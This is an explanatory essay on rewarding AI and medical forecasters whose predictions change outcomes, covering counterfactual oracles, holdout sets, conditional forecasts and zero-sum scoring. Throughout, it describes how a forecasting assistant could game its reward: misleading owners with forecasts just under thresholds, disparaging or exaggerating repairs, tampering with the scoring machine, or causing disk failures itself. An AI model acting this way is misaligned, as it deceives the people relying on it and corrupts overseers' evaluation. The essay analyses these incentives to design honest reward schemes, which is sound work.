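A developer can find out how often disks fail when nobody repairs them by withholding the assistant's warning from a few firms at random. The assistant still makes a forecast for those firms, but the forecast can't affect what happens to them, so an ordinary accuracy score works as well as it does for rain forecasts. However, some of those firms lose data that a warning would have saved.

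### Which risk a warning should state

"This patient is at high risk" can mean that she is at high risk without treatment, or that she is at high risk with or without it. A model fitted to ordinary hospital records instead estimates her risk given the treatment that similar patients usually receive.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, blame this ambiguity for much of the trouble with predictions that guide decisions. They write the recorded outcome as

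Y = D·Y¹ + (1 − D)·Y⁰,

where D is 1 if somebody acts and 0 if nobody does, Y¹ is the outcome with action, and Y⁰ is the outcome without it. Statisticians call Y¹ and Y⁰ potential outcomes, because only one of them ever happens. For the storage firms, Y⁰ averages 0.8 and Y¹ averages 0.05. An ordinary forecast predicts Y, which mixes the two.

One model predicts which pneumonia patients will die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of that rating would put them in danger.

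One possible response is to account for the doctors' reaction in the forecast and look for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after the doctors act on it. Zezulka and Genin explain why this would be bad for the patients. For an asthmatic, the only such forecast is a middling figure, which leads to middling care and leaves her worse off than she needed to be.

They also argue against choosing whichever figure leads to the best decision. In an invented example, an employment service wants more women to get training, and its caseworkers in Graz give the places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers therefore label more women as moderate-risk. The caseworkers notice the figures have shifted, suspect they are too low, and start giving the places to people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. A storage assistant that always said 99% to get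 the repair done might lose its owners' trust in the same way.

Zezulka and Genin propose that modellers estimate the outcome both with and without action, and report both estimates honestly. This assumes that the report affects only which action people choose, not how well each action works. The assumption could fail if doctors read that a patient will do well in hospital and become careless about her treatment. Cases where the warning was withheld help with one of the two estimates, the risk without action.

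### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned withholding into a reward scheme, which they call the counterfactual oracle. For the storage assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant writes its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the forecast, say with a probability of 5%.
3. If the forecast survives, the assistant gets a reward of zero and its part is over. Only then does the owner read it.
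4. If the draw erases the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits out the week, checks whether the storage failed, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Write ε for the probability of erasure. With the sign-reversed Brier score as the reward, a report of r earns on average

−ε[a(1 − a) + (r − a)²].

This is the rain forecaster's formula multiplied by ε. The owner never sees an erased forecast, so a stays at 0.8 whatever the assistant writes, and the best report is r = 0.8. The table compares scoring only erased forecasts with scoring every forecast, for the owner whose threshold is 0.70. Lower Brier scores are better.

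| Report | Score if the owner reads it | Score if the system erases it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The jump at the threshold has gone. Reporting 0.69 is now slightly worse than reporting 0.80, where before it was much better.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of two parallel worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second world, so the system gains nothing by influencing the first.

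Armstrong and O'Rourke worried mainly that a highly intelligent oracle might manipulate its users into releasing it, but they also tested the scheme on a more ordinary problem. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and investors saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8.

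The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on published ones. The reaction in this experiment was self-fulfilling, but the same gap would appear with warnings. The developer would have to disregard the storage assistant's poor scores on heeded forecasts.

The assistant no longer gains anything by staying silent, wording a warning vaguely or giving figures just below the threshold, since none of these changes the outcome when the owner reads nothing. It might still gain by waiting, because signs of failure build up during the week and a forecast made on the sixth day will usually be more accurate than one made on the first. The developer would have to set when each forecast is due and collect one for every system, not just those the assistant chooses to mention.

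The scheme also needs questions whose answers someone can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tries the treatment and records the result.

### How many warnings to withhold

Hospitals seldom train risk models by reward, but they can refit them using cases where the warning was withheld. A holdout set is a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Doctors treat these patients by ordinary judgement, and the hospital fits the next model to the patients' outcomes. This avoids refitting a model to outcomes that its own alerts influenced.

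Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. Their formula for the total cost of holding out n patients from a population of N is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score fitted to n held-out patients. A larger holdout set leaves more people without a score but makes the score better for everybody else. The best size is the point where holding out one more patient costs exactly as much as the improvement saves.

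If k₂(n) has the form c + d/n, for example, setting the derivative to zero gives a best size of √(dN/(k₁ − c)). Quadrupling the number of patients then only doubles the best size of the holdout set, so the share of patients held out shrinks as the population grows. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because costs can rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

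They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout set was about 10,300 pregnancies, or 2.6%. They estimated that withholding the score for this group would lead to at most a few dozen extra cases, out of about 8,200 in the whole population. The true number is uncertain because they had no access to the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients.

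They also compared holdout sets with keeping the old model and with naive updating. If the true risks drift over time, the excess cost of both alternatives grows at least in proportion to the population. With holdout sets and more frequent updates, it can grow as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population a thousand times larger would have a hundred times the excess cost. This result depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that a more accurate score always leads to better care.

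Withholding is much more expensive in the storage example, where an unwarned owner has no other guidance. Each withheld warning adds a − b = 0.75 failures on average. The standard error of the estimated risk, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(a(1 − a)/n) = 0.4/√n. For 1,000 firms:

| Warnings withheld | Extra failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 | 13 percentage points |
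| 50 | about 37 | 6 percentage points |
| 200 | 150 | 3 percentage points |

Halving the error takes four times as many withheld warnings. How many are worth withholding depends on the decision. With the cheap repair, the owner's threshold is 0.30, and ten withheld warnings would usually be enough to show that the risk is above it. With the expensive repair, the threshold is 0.70, and even 50 leave some doubt. But that repair saves an owner only 10 on average, so withholding 200 warnings costs those owners about 2,000 in total. A wrong decision would cost the other 800 owners about 8,000.

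Some unwarned owners will make the repair anyway, perhaps because they hear a disk grinding. If their share is q, the failure rate among withheld cases is a − q(a − b). When q is 20%, that rate is 65%, so a report of 0.65 scores best. This is the risk without a warning, but the owner needs to know the risk without a repair, which is higher. The difference could be large in hospitals, because doctors treat many patients without any help from a model.

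### People who were warned and did nothing

Owners who read the warning and ignored it might seem to provide the same evidence for free. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that such people are no substitute for a holdout set, even if the records show who had treatment. The reason is that people don't decide at random. Here are 1,000 storage systems with an average risk of 80%, half of them audibly grinding:

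| | Grinding disks | Quiet disks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 500 | 500 |
| Risk without repair | 95% | 65% |
| Share of owners who repair | 90% | 50% |
| Systems left unrepaired | 50 | 250 |
| Expected failures among these | 47.5 | 162.5 |

Of the 300 unrepaired systems, 210 fail, so the developer would estimate the risk at 70%. The estimate is too low because most owners of the worst disks made the repair and dropped out of the comparison.

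A standard correction is inverse probability weighting, which counts each unrepaired system more heavily the less likely it was to stay unrepaired. A grinding disk had a 10% chance of being left alone, so each one left alone counts as ten. A quiet disk had a 50% chance, so each counts as two. The weighted total is 500 grinding and 500 quiet disks, with 475 and 325 failures, and the estimate comes to 80%. In general,

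estimated risk without action = (1/N) Σ (1 − Dᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the probability that somebody takes the precaution in a case like i. To score the assistant's forecasts instead of estimating the risk, the developer would replace Yᵢ with the squared error of each forecast.

The correction works only if the records contain everything that affects both the decision and the risk. If nobody had recorded the grinding, every system would get the same weight and the estimate would stay at 70%. Every kind of case must also have some chance of going without the precaution. If 99% of the owners with grinding disks made the repair, only about five unrepaired systems of that kind would be left, each counting as a hundred, and one failure more or less would move the estimate by 10 percentage points. If all of those owners made the repair, no such systems would be left to weight.

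The developer also has to know the probabilities. Random withholding helps greatly here because the developer sets them. If the system erases 5% of forecasts, each erased forecast counts as twenty.

### Monitoring a model while doctors act on it

Hospitals often can't randomize, and the probability that a doctor will treat is hard to estimate because it changes as doctors learn to trust a model. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which a model's deterioration can be detected from untreated patients alone.

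The method compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. For example, it checks whether about 80% of untreated patients with a forecast of 80% have the event. This is valid if, among patients with the same forecast, doctors' choices about whom to treat are unrelated to the remaining differences in risk. The method can also account for other recorded features.

A second condition allows for unrecorded reasons, provided the bias they cause stays constant. In the storage table, the failure rate among unrepaired systems understates the true risk by 10 percentage points. If that rate later dropped from 70% to 50% while the bias stayed the same, the true risk would have dropped from 80% to 60%. The developer could detect the change without knowing the true risk at either time.

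In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that too much trust in a model could hide its deterioration. Their simulated doctors treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50%. When the risks had changed mostly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because few of those patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the risks had changed as much for low-risk patients. The method also lost power if doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating shifted at the same time as the risks.

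*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment for patients who worry them. If they favour patients with a high predicted risk, the model's precision looks too low and its negative predictive value too high. Ansari and colleagues had found that preventing harm leaves the negative predictive value unchanged, but they assumed that patients without an alert get their usual care. A doctor who sees a risk figure for every patient may also book appointments for those just below the alert level, which leaves the untreated patients at lower risk than the group as a whole.

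Feng and colleagues therefore define accuracy separately for each treatment, as how often the forecast would be right if every patient had that treatment. They compare three standards a hospital could monitor: average accuracy, accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether the forecasts are too extreme for any subgroup. The average is the easiest to interpret, but it can stay the same while the model gets worse for some patients. The third standard is the strictest and can reveal a problem sooner, but an alarm might concern only a very small group. A hospital can check each standard by randomizing patients between the two treatments or by using ordinary records, which again require assumptions about why doctors chose as they did.

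### Harms too serious or too rare

Withholding 50 storage warnings means letting about 37 firms lose data that the developer could have helped them save. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that holdout sets look ethically doubtful, but argue that refusing to use one can be worse, because a biased model affects everyone while a holdout set confines the harm to the people in it. They accept that this argument doesn't apply where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. Holdout sets are better suited to conditions that aren't life-threatening and that doctors already detect fairly well, such as tooth decay.

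The argument for withholding warnings is strongest while nobody knows how good the warnings are. After the first 50 withheld warnings, the storage developer has good evidence that the danger is real and would learn much less from withholding another 50. Evaluation could stop there, but a reward based on erased forecasts requires the developer to keep erasing them for as long as training continues. The developer could erase only warnings about minor failures, such as a broken printer, and hope that the assistant remains honest about serious ones, but the reward would not ensure this.

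*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. It proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so no owner has to go without a warning. The system gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. But the planning model must then contain the right failure rate for unwarned owners, which the developer can't get from records of heeded warnings.

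Rare disasters are hard to score this way even where withholding warnings is acceptable. If the risk without action is 1 in 1,000, estimating it with a standard error half its size takes about 4,000 withheld warnings, and about four disasters would happen in those cases. For an event that can happen only once, such as the failure of a particular dam, withholding the warning can't show how often it would have been right. The developer could only score the forecaster on other dams and assume that its accuracy carries over.

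### Leaks between forecasters

An owner who misses one warning may get another from somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this. Suppose an owner always consults a second assistant when the first one's warning is erased, and the second also has 5% of its forecasts erased. She then gets a warning and makes the repair 95% of the time, so her risk is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%. The first assistant would therefore score best by reporting 0.09 instead of 0.80.

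The same thing can happen without anybody planning it if several companies run assistants with separate random draws. Two assistants would both be silent in only 1 case in 400, compared with 1 in 20 if they shared a draw. In hospitals, doctors may learn what raises a score and apply the lesson to held-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, though this doesn't help if those doctors carry over earlier lessons.

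### Forecasters that can tell when they are being scored

The reward is zero whenever the owner reads the forecast, so it doesn't directly encourage honesty in those cases. An assistant that could predict which forecasts the system would erase could be accurate in those and write anything in the rest. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the system must therefore choose at random whether to erase a forecast only after it is written, and the assistant must be unable to predict the choice. The scored cases are then a random sample of all cases, so an assistant that behaves well in them should also behave well in the rest.

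Participants in AI-safety forums disagree about whether choosing training data this way is enough. Supporters argue that if nobody reads a forecast before the outcome is known, training on that outcome can't reward the forecast's influence, because it had none. Sceptics reply that a very capable model that understands the consequences of its forecasts might exploit its influence even if training never rewarded this. Others find that scenario far-fetched.

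The comments on Dai's post contain a related argument. Dai had claimed that a forecaster can't cheat if its answer goes only to a simple program that compares it with an independently recorded outcome. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable forecaster might find a way to tamper with. Another participant replied that ordinary training wouldn't push a system towards tampering. Dai came to accept part of the objection. A forecaster that aims for real accuracy and one that aims for a high recorded score behave identically in training until they have an opportunity to tamper, so they can't be distinguished by score. Even a forecaster that aims for real accuracy might try to change the outcome to fit its forecast.

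Rubi and Johannes also think that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only as far as they make the system ignore the consequences of its predictions. They add that this depends on how the model internally represents the imagined situation, which nobody can tell from its scores.

Because the storage assistant looks after the firm's computers, it could change an outcome without hacking anything. After forecasting a failure, it could put extra load on the disks or skip a routine backup check. Erasing the forecast keeps the owner from reading and reacting to it, but doesn't stop the assistant from causing the failure itself. A developer who relied on this scoring would do better to have one system make the forecasts and another manage the disks.

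## Rewarding forecasts for each choice, and rewarding the user's result

Withholding warnings means some firms lose data they could have saved. A developer who wants every owner to get a warning can instead change what the assistant forecasts, or stop scoring forecasts and reward the assistant for the owner's result. Neither approach has to treat a heeded warning as an error. But the log still contains only one outcome per firm, which causes new problems.

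### A forecast for each action

A conditional forecast such as "80% if you do nothing, 5% if you repair" is still correct after the owner makes the repair. It is also more useful to her than a single probability. A failure costs her 100, so the repair is worth 100 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 75, and she can compare that with the repair's price.

The developer can check only one of the two numbers. If she makes the repair, there is an outcome to set against the 5% but none to set against the 80%. Write f₀ for the reported risk without the repair and f₁ for the reported risk with it. The expected Brier score is

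- a(1 − a) + (f₀ − a)² if she does nothing
- b(1 − b) + (f₁ − b)² if she makes the repair.

An honest forecast leads her to make the repair at either price and scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the assistant misled her into leaving the system alone, it would score 0.16 at best. Lower scores are better, so the assistant does better by being honest. The single figure of 80% scored 0.61.

The answer is different if the disks are in worse shape, with a 95% risk of failure, and a repair costing 25 still leaves a 40% risk.

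| | Original example | Worse disks, weaker repair |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without repair | 80% | 95% |
| Risk with repair | 5% | 40% |
| Best Brier score without repair | 0.16 | 0.0475 |
| Best Brier score with repair | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Owner's average cost without repair | 80 | 95 |
| Owner's average cost with repair | 30 | 65 |

The weaker repair is still well worth its price, but the assistant now scores better if the owner doesn't make it. The assistant can forecast a 95% chance of failure if she does nothing and 90% if she makes the repair. She concludes that the repair is worth only 5 and keeps her money. About 95% of such systems then fail, as forecast, and nobody tests the 90% forecast. The assistant's record looks excellent, but each owner is worse off by 30 on average.

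The gap between the two best scores is

a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b),

so inaction scores better whenever a + b is greater than 1. Under the right-or-wrong reward, silence won when a + b was less than 1. Conditional forecasts therefore protect warnings about dangers with a good remedy and leave those with a poor remedy exposed.

When a + b is less than 1, the assistant can gain by exaggerating. For example, an owner's disks might have a 30% risk, which a repair costing 65 would lower to 5%. The repair isn't worth making, because it would avoid an expected loss of only 25. An honest forecast scores 0.21. If the assistant instead says "90% if you do nothing", the owner makes the repair and the score improves to 0.0475.

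Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor gives a single number, it scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care. If it gives a conditional forecast for each choice, it scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and more than 90% with it, which makes the care look harmful.

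### Why a better accuracy score doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that this problem affects every symmetric scoring rule if the person who asked for the forecasts takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. That is the most natural decision rule, or way of turning forecasts into a choice, and Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with introducing the idea of a decision rule. Symmetric scoring rules fail to give the forecaster good incentives in this case. They treat all outcomes alike, so they pay as much for correctly predicting a disaster as for correctly predicting a success.

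In their example, as Hudson retells it, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The forecaster receives the log score, where higher is better. Honest forecasts lead the decision maker to take the first action, which gives the forecaster an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

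The impossibility isn't absolute, because Othman and Sandholm also constructed a scoring rule that does have good incentives. It can't be symmetric. A small example shows how treating success and failure differently can help. Let s be the true chance that the storage survives under the action taken, and r the reported chance. Pay the assistant 2r − r² if the storage survives and −r² if it fails. The expected payment is

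s² − (r − s)².

The assistant still does best by reporting r = s, as with the Brier score, but the most it can earn is now s², which rises with the chance of survival. In the case with the weaker repair, it can earn 0.36 if the owner makes the repair and 0.0025 if she doesn't, so it no longer gains by disparaging the repair.

This formula counts only failures, so it would also favour spending 65 to cut a 30% risk to 5%. The reward has to include the owner's repair cost to avoid that.

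### Rewarding the owner's result

A utility reward measures how well things went for the owner, including the cost of any precaution. In the original example, a heeded warning costs the firm 30 on average with the cheap repair and 70 with the expensive one, while silence costs 80. If the reward is the negative of the firm's total cost, warning earns a higher reward than silence at both repair prices.

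If owners heed warnings at rate h, the assistant earns an average of −80 + 50h per warning for the cheap repair and −80 + 10h for the expensive one. Both rewards rise with h, so the assistant gains by giving clear, timely warnings that people believe, whereas the right-or-wrong reward was higher when people ignored them. A utility reward also discourages false alarms, because an owner with healthy disks who makes the repair loses 25 for no benefit.

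Individual cases can still look unfair. With the cheap repair, the possible rewards are:

| | No failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Owner makes the repair | −25 | −125 |
| Owner does nothing | 0 | −100 |

A successful warning earns −25, while an assistant that says nothing and gets lucky earns 0. Warning earns more only on average, so the developer needs enough cases for a reliable average. With 100 warned firms and 100 unwarned ones, the typical random error in the difference between their average rewards is about 4.6. That is small compared with the true difference of 50 for the cheap repair, but almost half the true difference of 10 for the expensive one.

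Rare disasters are much harder. Suppose a failure would cost 100,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a repair costing 25 removes the risk. The repair saves a net 75 on average. But in about nine out of ten groups of 100 unwarned firms, nothing fails, so not warning looks better by 25 per firm. A developer who trained the assistant on a few such groups would probably teach it not to warn.

### Choosing a baseline

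A developer can make the rewards easier to interpret by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of how the firm would have done without the warning. With a baseline cost of 80, a successful warning earns 80 − 25 = 55 instead of −25. On average, warnings earn 50 and silence earns 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns more, and silence still earns 80 in a case where the firm gets lucky.

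The baseline must not come from the assistant's own forecast. Suppose the developer calculates it as 100 times the risk that the assistant reports for doing nothing. If the assistant honestly reports 80%, it earns 80 − 30 = 50 on average. If it reports 100%, it earns 70 for the same repair. Worse, the assistant can report a 99% risk for healthy disks. The owner then makes a useless repair, and the assistant earns 99 − 25 = 74, more than it earns for the honest warning, because it gets credit for preventing a failure that would never have happened.

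If the baseline is a single average for all firms, an assistant that can choose which firms to advise could pick those with healthy disks, say nothing, and collect 80 from each. The baseline therefore has to fit the individual case and come from something the assistant can't influence, such as the failure rate among similar firms whose warnings were withheld at random.

Researchers who train teams of agents use a more exact comparison, called a difference reward. It is the team's result minus the result it would have had without that agent's contribution. For the storage assistant, it would be the owner's result minus the result she would have had if the assistant had stayed silent. With the cheap repair, a hundred warned firms would look like this, provided the repair never causes a failure:

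| Firms | Result with the warning | Result without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | −25 | −100 | 75 |
| 20 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | −125 | −100 | −25 |

The average is 50 again, but the assistant now earns exactly 0 whenever it stays silent, so it can't benefit from luck. However, the developer needs both results for each firm, which only a simulation can supply.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, make the same kind of comparison but count losses separately from gains. They define harm as how much worse off somebody is than they would have been under a default action, and they subtract an extra penalty for harm from the utility. If the default is silence, the cheap repair brings an average benefit of 56.25 and an average harm of 6.25, because 25 firms pay for a repair that doesn't help them. For the expensive repair, the figures are 26.25 and 16.25.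 If the penalty makes harm count double, warning about the cheap repair earns 43.75 but warning about the expensive one earns −6.25, so the assistant learns not to warn about the expensive one.

The result also depends on the default. If owners normally receive warnings, silence harms them, and the same penalty favours warning at both prices.

Measuring harm requires more information than measuring the average difference. Randomly withholding the repair can show that 80% of systems fail without it and 5% fail with it, but not whether those 5% would have failed anyway. If the repair had caused all of those failures, the average saving would still be 50, but the average harm would be 10 instead of 6.25.

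### Paying the adviser in shares

A firm can pay a consultant in shares, so that he gains when his advice works. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every reward with the right incentives has roughly this form. In their setting, an expert recommends an action to a decision maker, called the principal, and predicts what will happen if she takes it. She follows the recommendation, and the expert's payment depends on his prediction and on what happens.

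They prove that such a payment can strictly reward an honest recommendation and honesty about the outcome's expected utility, but not honesty about any other feature of the outcome. Paying the expert for accuracy about anything else would push him towards recommending predictable actions. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, an expert who forecasts honestly earns 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

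The simplest reward that works is a fixed share of the principal's result. To learn the expected result as well, she can offer shares at rising prices. In one version, an expert who predicts an average result of m gets m shares for a total price of m²/2, and each share pays the actual result. If the true average is μ, his expected profit is

mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The last term is zero when he reports m = μ, and the rest grows with μ as long as μ is positive. So he wants to predict honestly and to recommend the action with the best average result.

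For the storage firm, let the result be (100 − total cost) / 100, which averages 0.70 with the cheap repair and 0.20 without a repair. Honest advice to make the repair earns 0.245, while advising the owner to do nothing earns at most 0.02. With the expensive repair, the average result is 0.30 and the honest advice earns 0.045, which is still more than 0.02.

The guarantee covers less than the owner might want. If the assistant predicts an average cost of 30 and the repair costs 25, she can work out that a 5% risk remains, but only because there are just two possible outcomes. If the system could also lose part of its data, the same average cost could mean a frequent small loss or a rare large one, and the payment wouldn't reward the assistant for telling her which. The payment also doesn't reward accuracy about the 80% risk if she does nothing, the figure in the original warning.

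### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues apply a similar idea to conditional forecasts. They reward the assistant with a utility score, which equals the utility the owner gets from the action that looks best according to the assistant's forecast. They prove that correct forecasts earn the highest expected score if the owner takes that action and the forecast influences the outcome only through the action.

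But many false forecasts earn the same score. Any forecast in which the repair lowers the risk by at least 25 percentage points leads the owner to make the cheap repair. A forecast of 99% if the owner does nothing and 1% if they make the repair therefore earns as much as the honest forecast of 80% and 5%.

They also reward accuracy by adding a proper scoring rule with a small weight. They put both parts of the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and require the weight to be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. The accuracy part is then too small to give a worse action a higher expected reward than a better one.

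Take the worse disks with the weaker repair. If a total cost of 125 counts as 0 and no cost counts as 1, the repair gives the owner an expected utility of 0.48 and doing nothing gives her 0.24. The gap is 0.24, so the developer could give accuracy a weight of 0.2. With an accuracy score of 1 minus the Brier score, the totals are:

| | Utility | Weighted accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast, owner makes the repair | 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152 | 0.632 |
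| Assistant disparages the repair, owner does nothing | 0.24 | 0.2 × 0.9525 = 0.1905 | 0.4305 |

Disparaging the repair still improves the assistant's accuracy score, but the assistant loses much more in utility than it gains in accuracy. The honest forecast therefore earns a higher total, and the 40% must be accurate to earn all of it.

The developer has to know the smallest gap in advance. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable for a yes-or-no choice about a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation. The smallest gap is harder to know for storage repairs at many different prices. In the original example, the gap shrinks to nothing as the price approaches 75, so no fixed weight is safe for every case.

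A weight that is too large may do little damage, though. The best possible Brier scores for two yes-or-no forecasts can differ by at most 0.25, so the assistant would give up at most a quarter of the weight in utility for a better accuracy score. With a weight of 0.2, that is 0.05 on the utility scale, or about 6 of the owner's 125 units.

### Removing the bonus for predictable outcomes

Boeken and colleagues also propose a score that needs no measure of utility. It estimates only the misreporting penalty in the expected Brier score and leaves out p(1 − p), the part that favours predictable outcomes.

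Suppose the assistant gives the same forecast, f, to n similar firms that all take the same action, and a share p̂ of them have a failure. The estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (p − f)², where p is the true risk under that action. Because of the n − 1, each action needs at least two outcomes. For example, take two repaired systems, each with a 5% risk and a correct forecast:

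| | Probability | Estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | 90.25% | 0.0025 |
| One fails | 9.5% | −0.0475 |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 0.9025 |

The average is exactly zero, although no individual result is. A developer who left out the correction and used (p̂ − f)² would keep part of the bonus for predictable outcomes, because the average would include an extra p(1 − p)/n. With one firm, (p̂ − f)² is the ordinary Brier score, while with ten firms a tenth of the bonus remains.

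This score no longer rewards the assistant for disparaging the weaker repair, but doesn't penalize it for doing so. The forecast "95% if you do nothing, 90% if you repair" leads every owner to do nothing, and the 95% is correct, so the expected penalty is zero. The expected penalty for the honest forecast is also zero, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one over the other.

The tie would break if, say, 10% of owners made the repair whatever the assistant said. The false 90% forecast would then add an expected penalty of 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.40)² = 0.025, and only the honest forecast would score zero. Boeken and colleagues show that the method strictly rewards honesty about every action as long as each has some chance of being taken. Otherwise, it strictly rewards honesty only about the action taken.

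The method suits a company that looks after many similar systems, but not a warning about a single dam, because one dam will never produce two comparable outcomes.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the same bonus by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If the owner chooses an action with a predictable outcome, all their accuracy scores rise equally and the gain cancels out. A forecaster can therefore gain only by predicting the outcome of the chosen action more accurately than the others do.

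The owner also needs a way to combine the forecasts. She could use the more favourable forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best. Suppose two assistants both say "95% if you do nothing, 90% if you repair" about the worse disks. If one of them switches to the honest 40% for the repair, the owner goes ahead with it. The honest assistant then has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and beats the other, which has 0.49, by 0.25. If one assistant exaggerated how well the repair works, the other could again win by giving the true figure.

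Hudson proves that, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the owner takes the action she really prefers and every forecaster is honest about that action. With two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead, provided she cares about expected utility. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule outside this zero-sum family achieves this result, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

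Having several forecasters isn't enough. Othman and Sandholm found that in a decision market, where several agents trade with an automated market maker, an agent can always gain by exaggerating. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting experts bet against the principal's project, because they could then profit when it goes badly.

Hudson tested the zero-sum score in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a user chose an action based on the forecasts. The training algorithm took into account how each forecast affected the choice, so models could learn to manipulate the user. Models trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility levelled off. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and utility both kept rising.

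In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate. One remedy stopped the algorithm from accounting for the forecast's influence, which is like training only on past events. Another used the same model to make two slightly different forecasts and scored them against each other. The second remedy removed the manipulation faster and more completely, and users did better. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast then scores better if its action is chosen.

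The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters built by two companies from different data might not, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. The score also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take, but the user can strengthen it by choosing at random among a few acceptable actions. Earlier work by Chen and others required the user to have some chance of taking every action, including terrible ones, but Hudson's version lets the user rule those out.

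All conditional forecasts also depend on a sufficiently detailed list of actions. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that he won't enjoy his meal might lead him to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. Similarly, "if you repair" could cover anything from replacing one disk to replacing the whole system, and the forecast might affect which of these the owner chooses. According to Hudson, a long list need not be a burden, because the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of its length.

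### A stake in the owner's decision

Under zero-sum competition, the owner judges which outcome she prefers. A utility reward requires the developer to measure how good each outcome is for her, and the measurement can be wrong. This was easy to measure in the simulated television shop, but it would be harder for a storage repair, which might interrupt work for two days or expose customers' files. Some of the harm might appear only months later. Hudson adds that an outcome can change what the decision maker wants, or her ability to report it.

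Suppose the repair's invoice is for 25, but the disruption costs the owner another 60. The repair then costs her 85 and is worth only 75, so she should leave the system alone. She knows about the disruption, so she would leave it alone if the assistant gave the honest forecast of 80% if she does nothing and 5% if she makes the repair. But the developer's records contain only the invoice, so the assistant's reward averages −30 if she makes the repair and −80 if she doesn't. The assistant can get her to make the repair by forecasting 95% if she does nothing and 5% if she repairs. This leaves her worse off by 10 on average and raises the assistant's average reward by 50.

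Adding a small reward for accuracy wouldn't prevent this. She makes the repair, so the developer can score only the 5%, which is correct, and not the forecast for skipping the repair, which is the lie.

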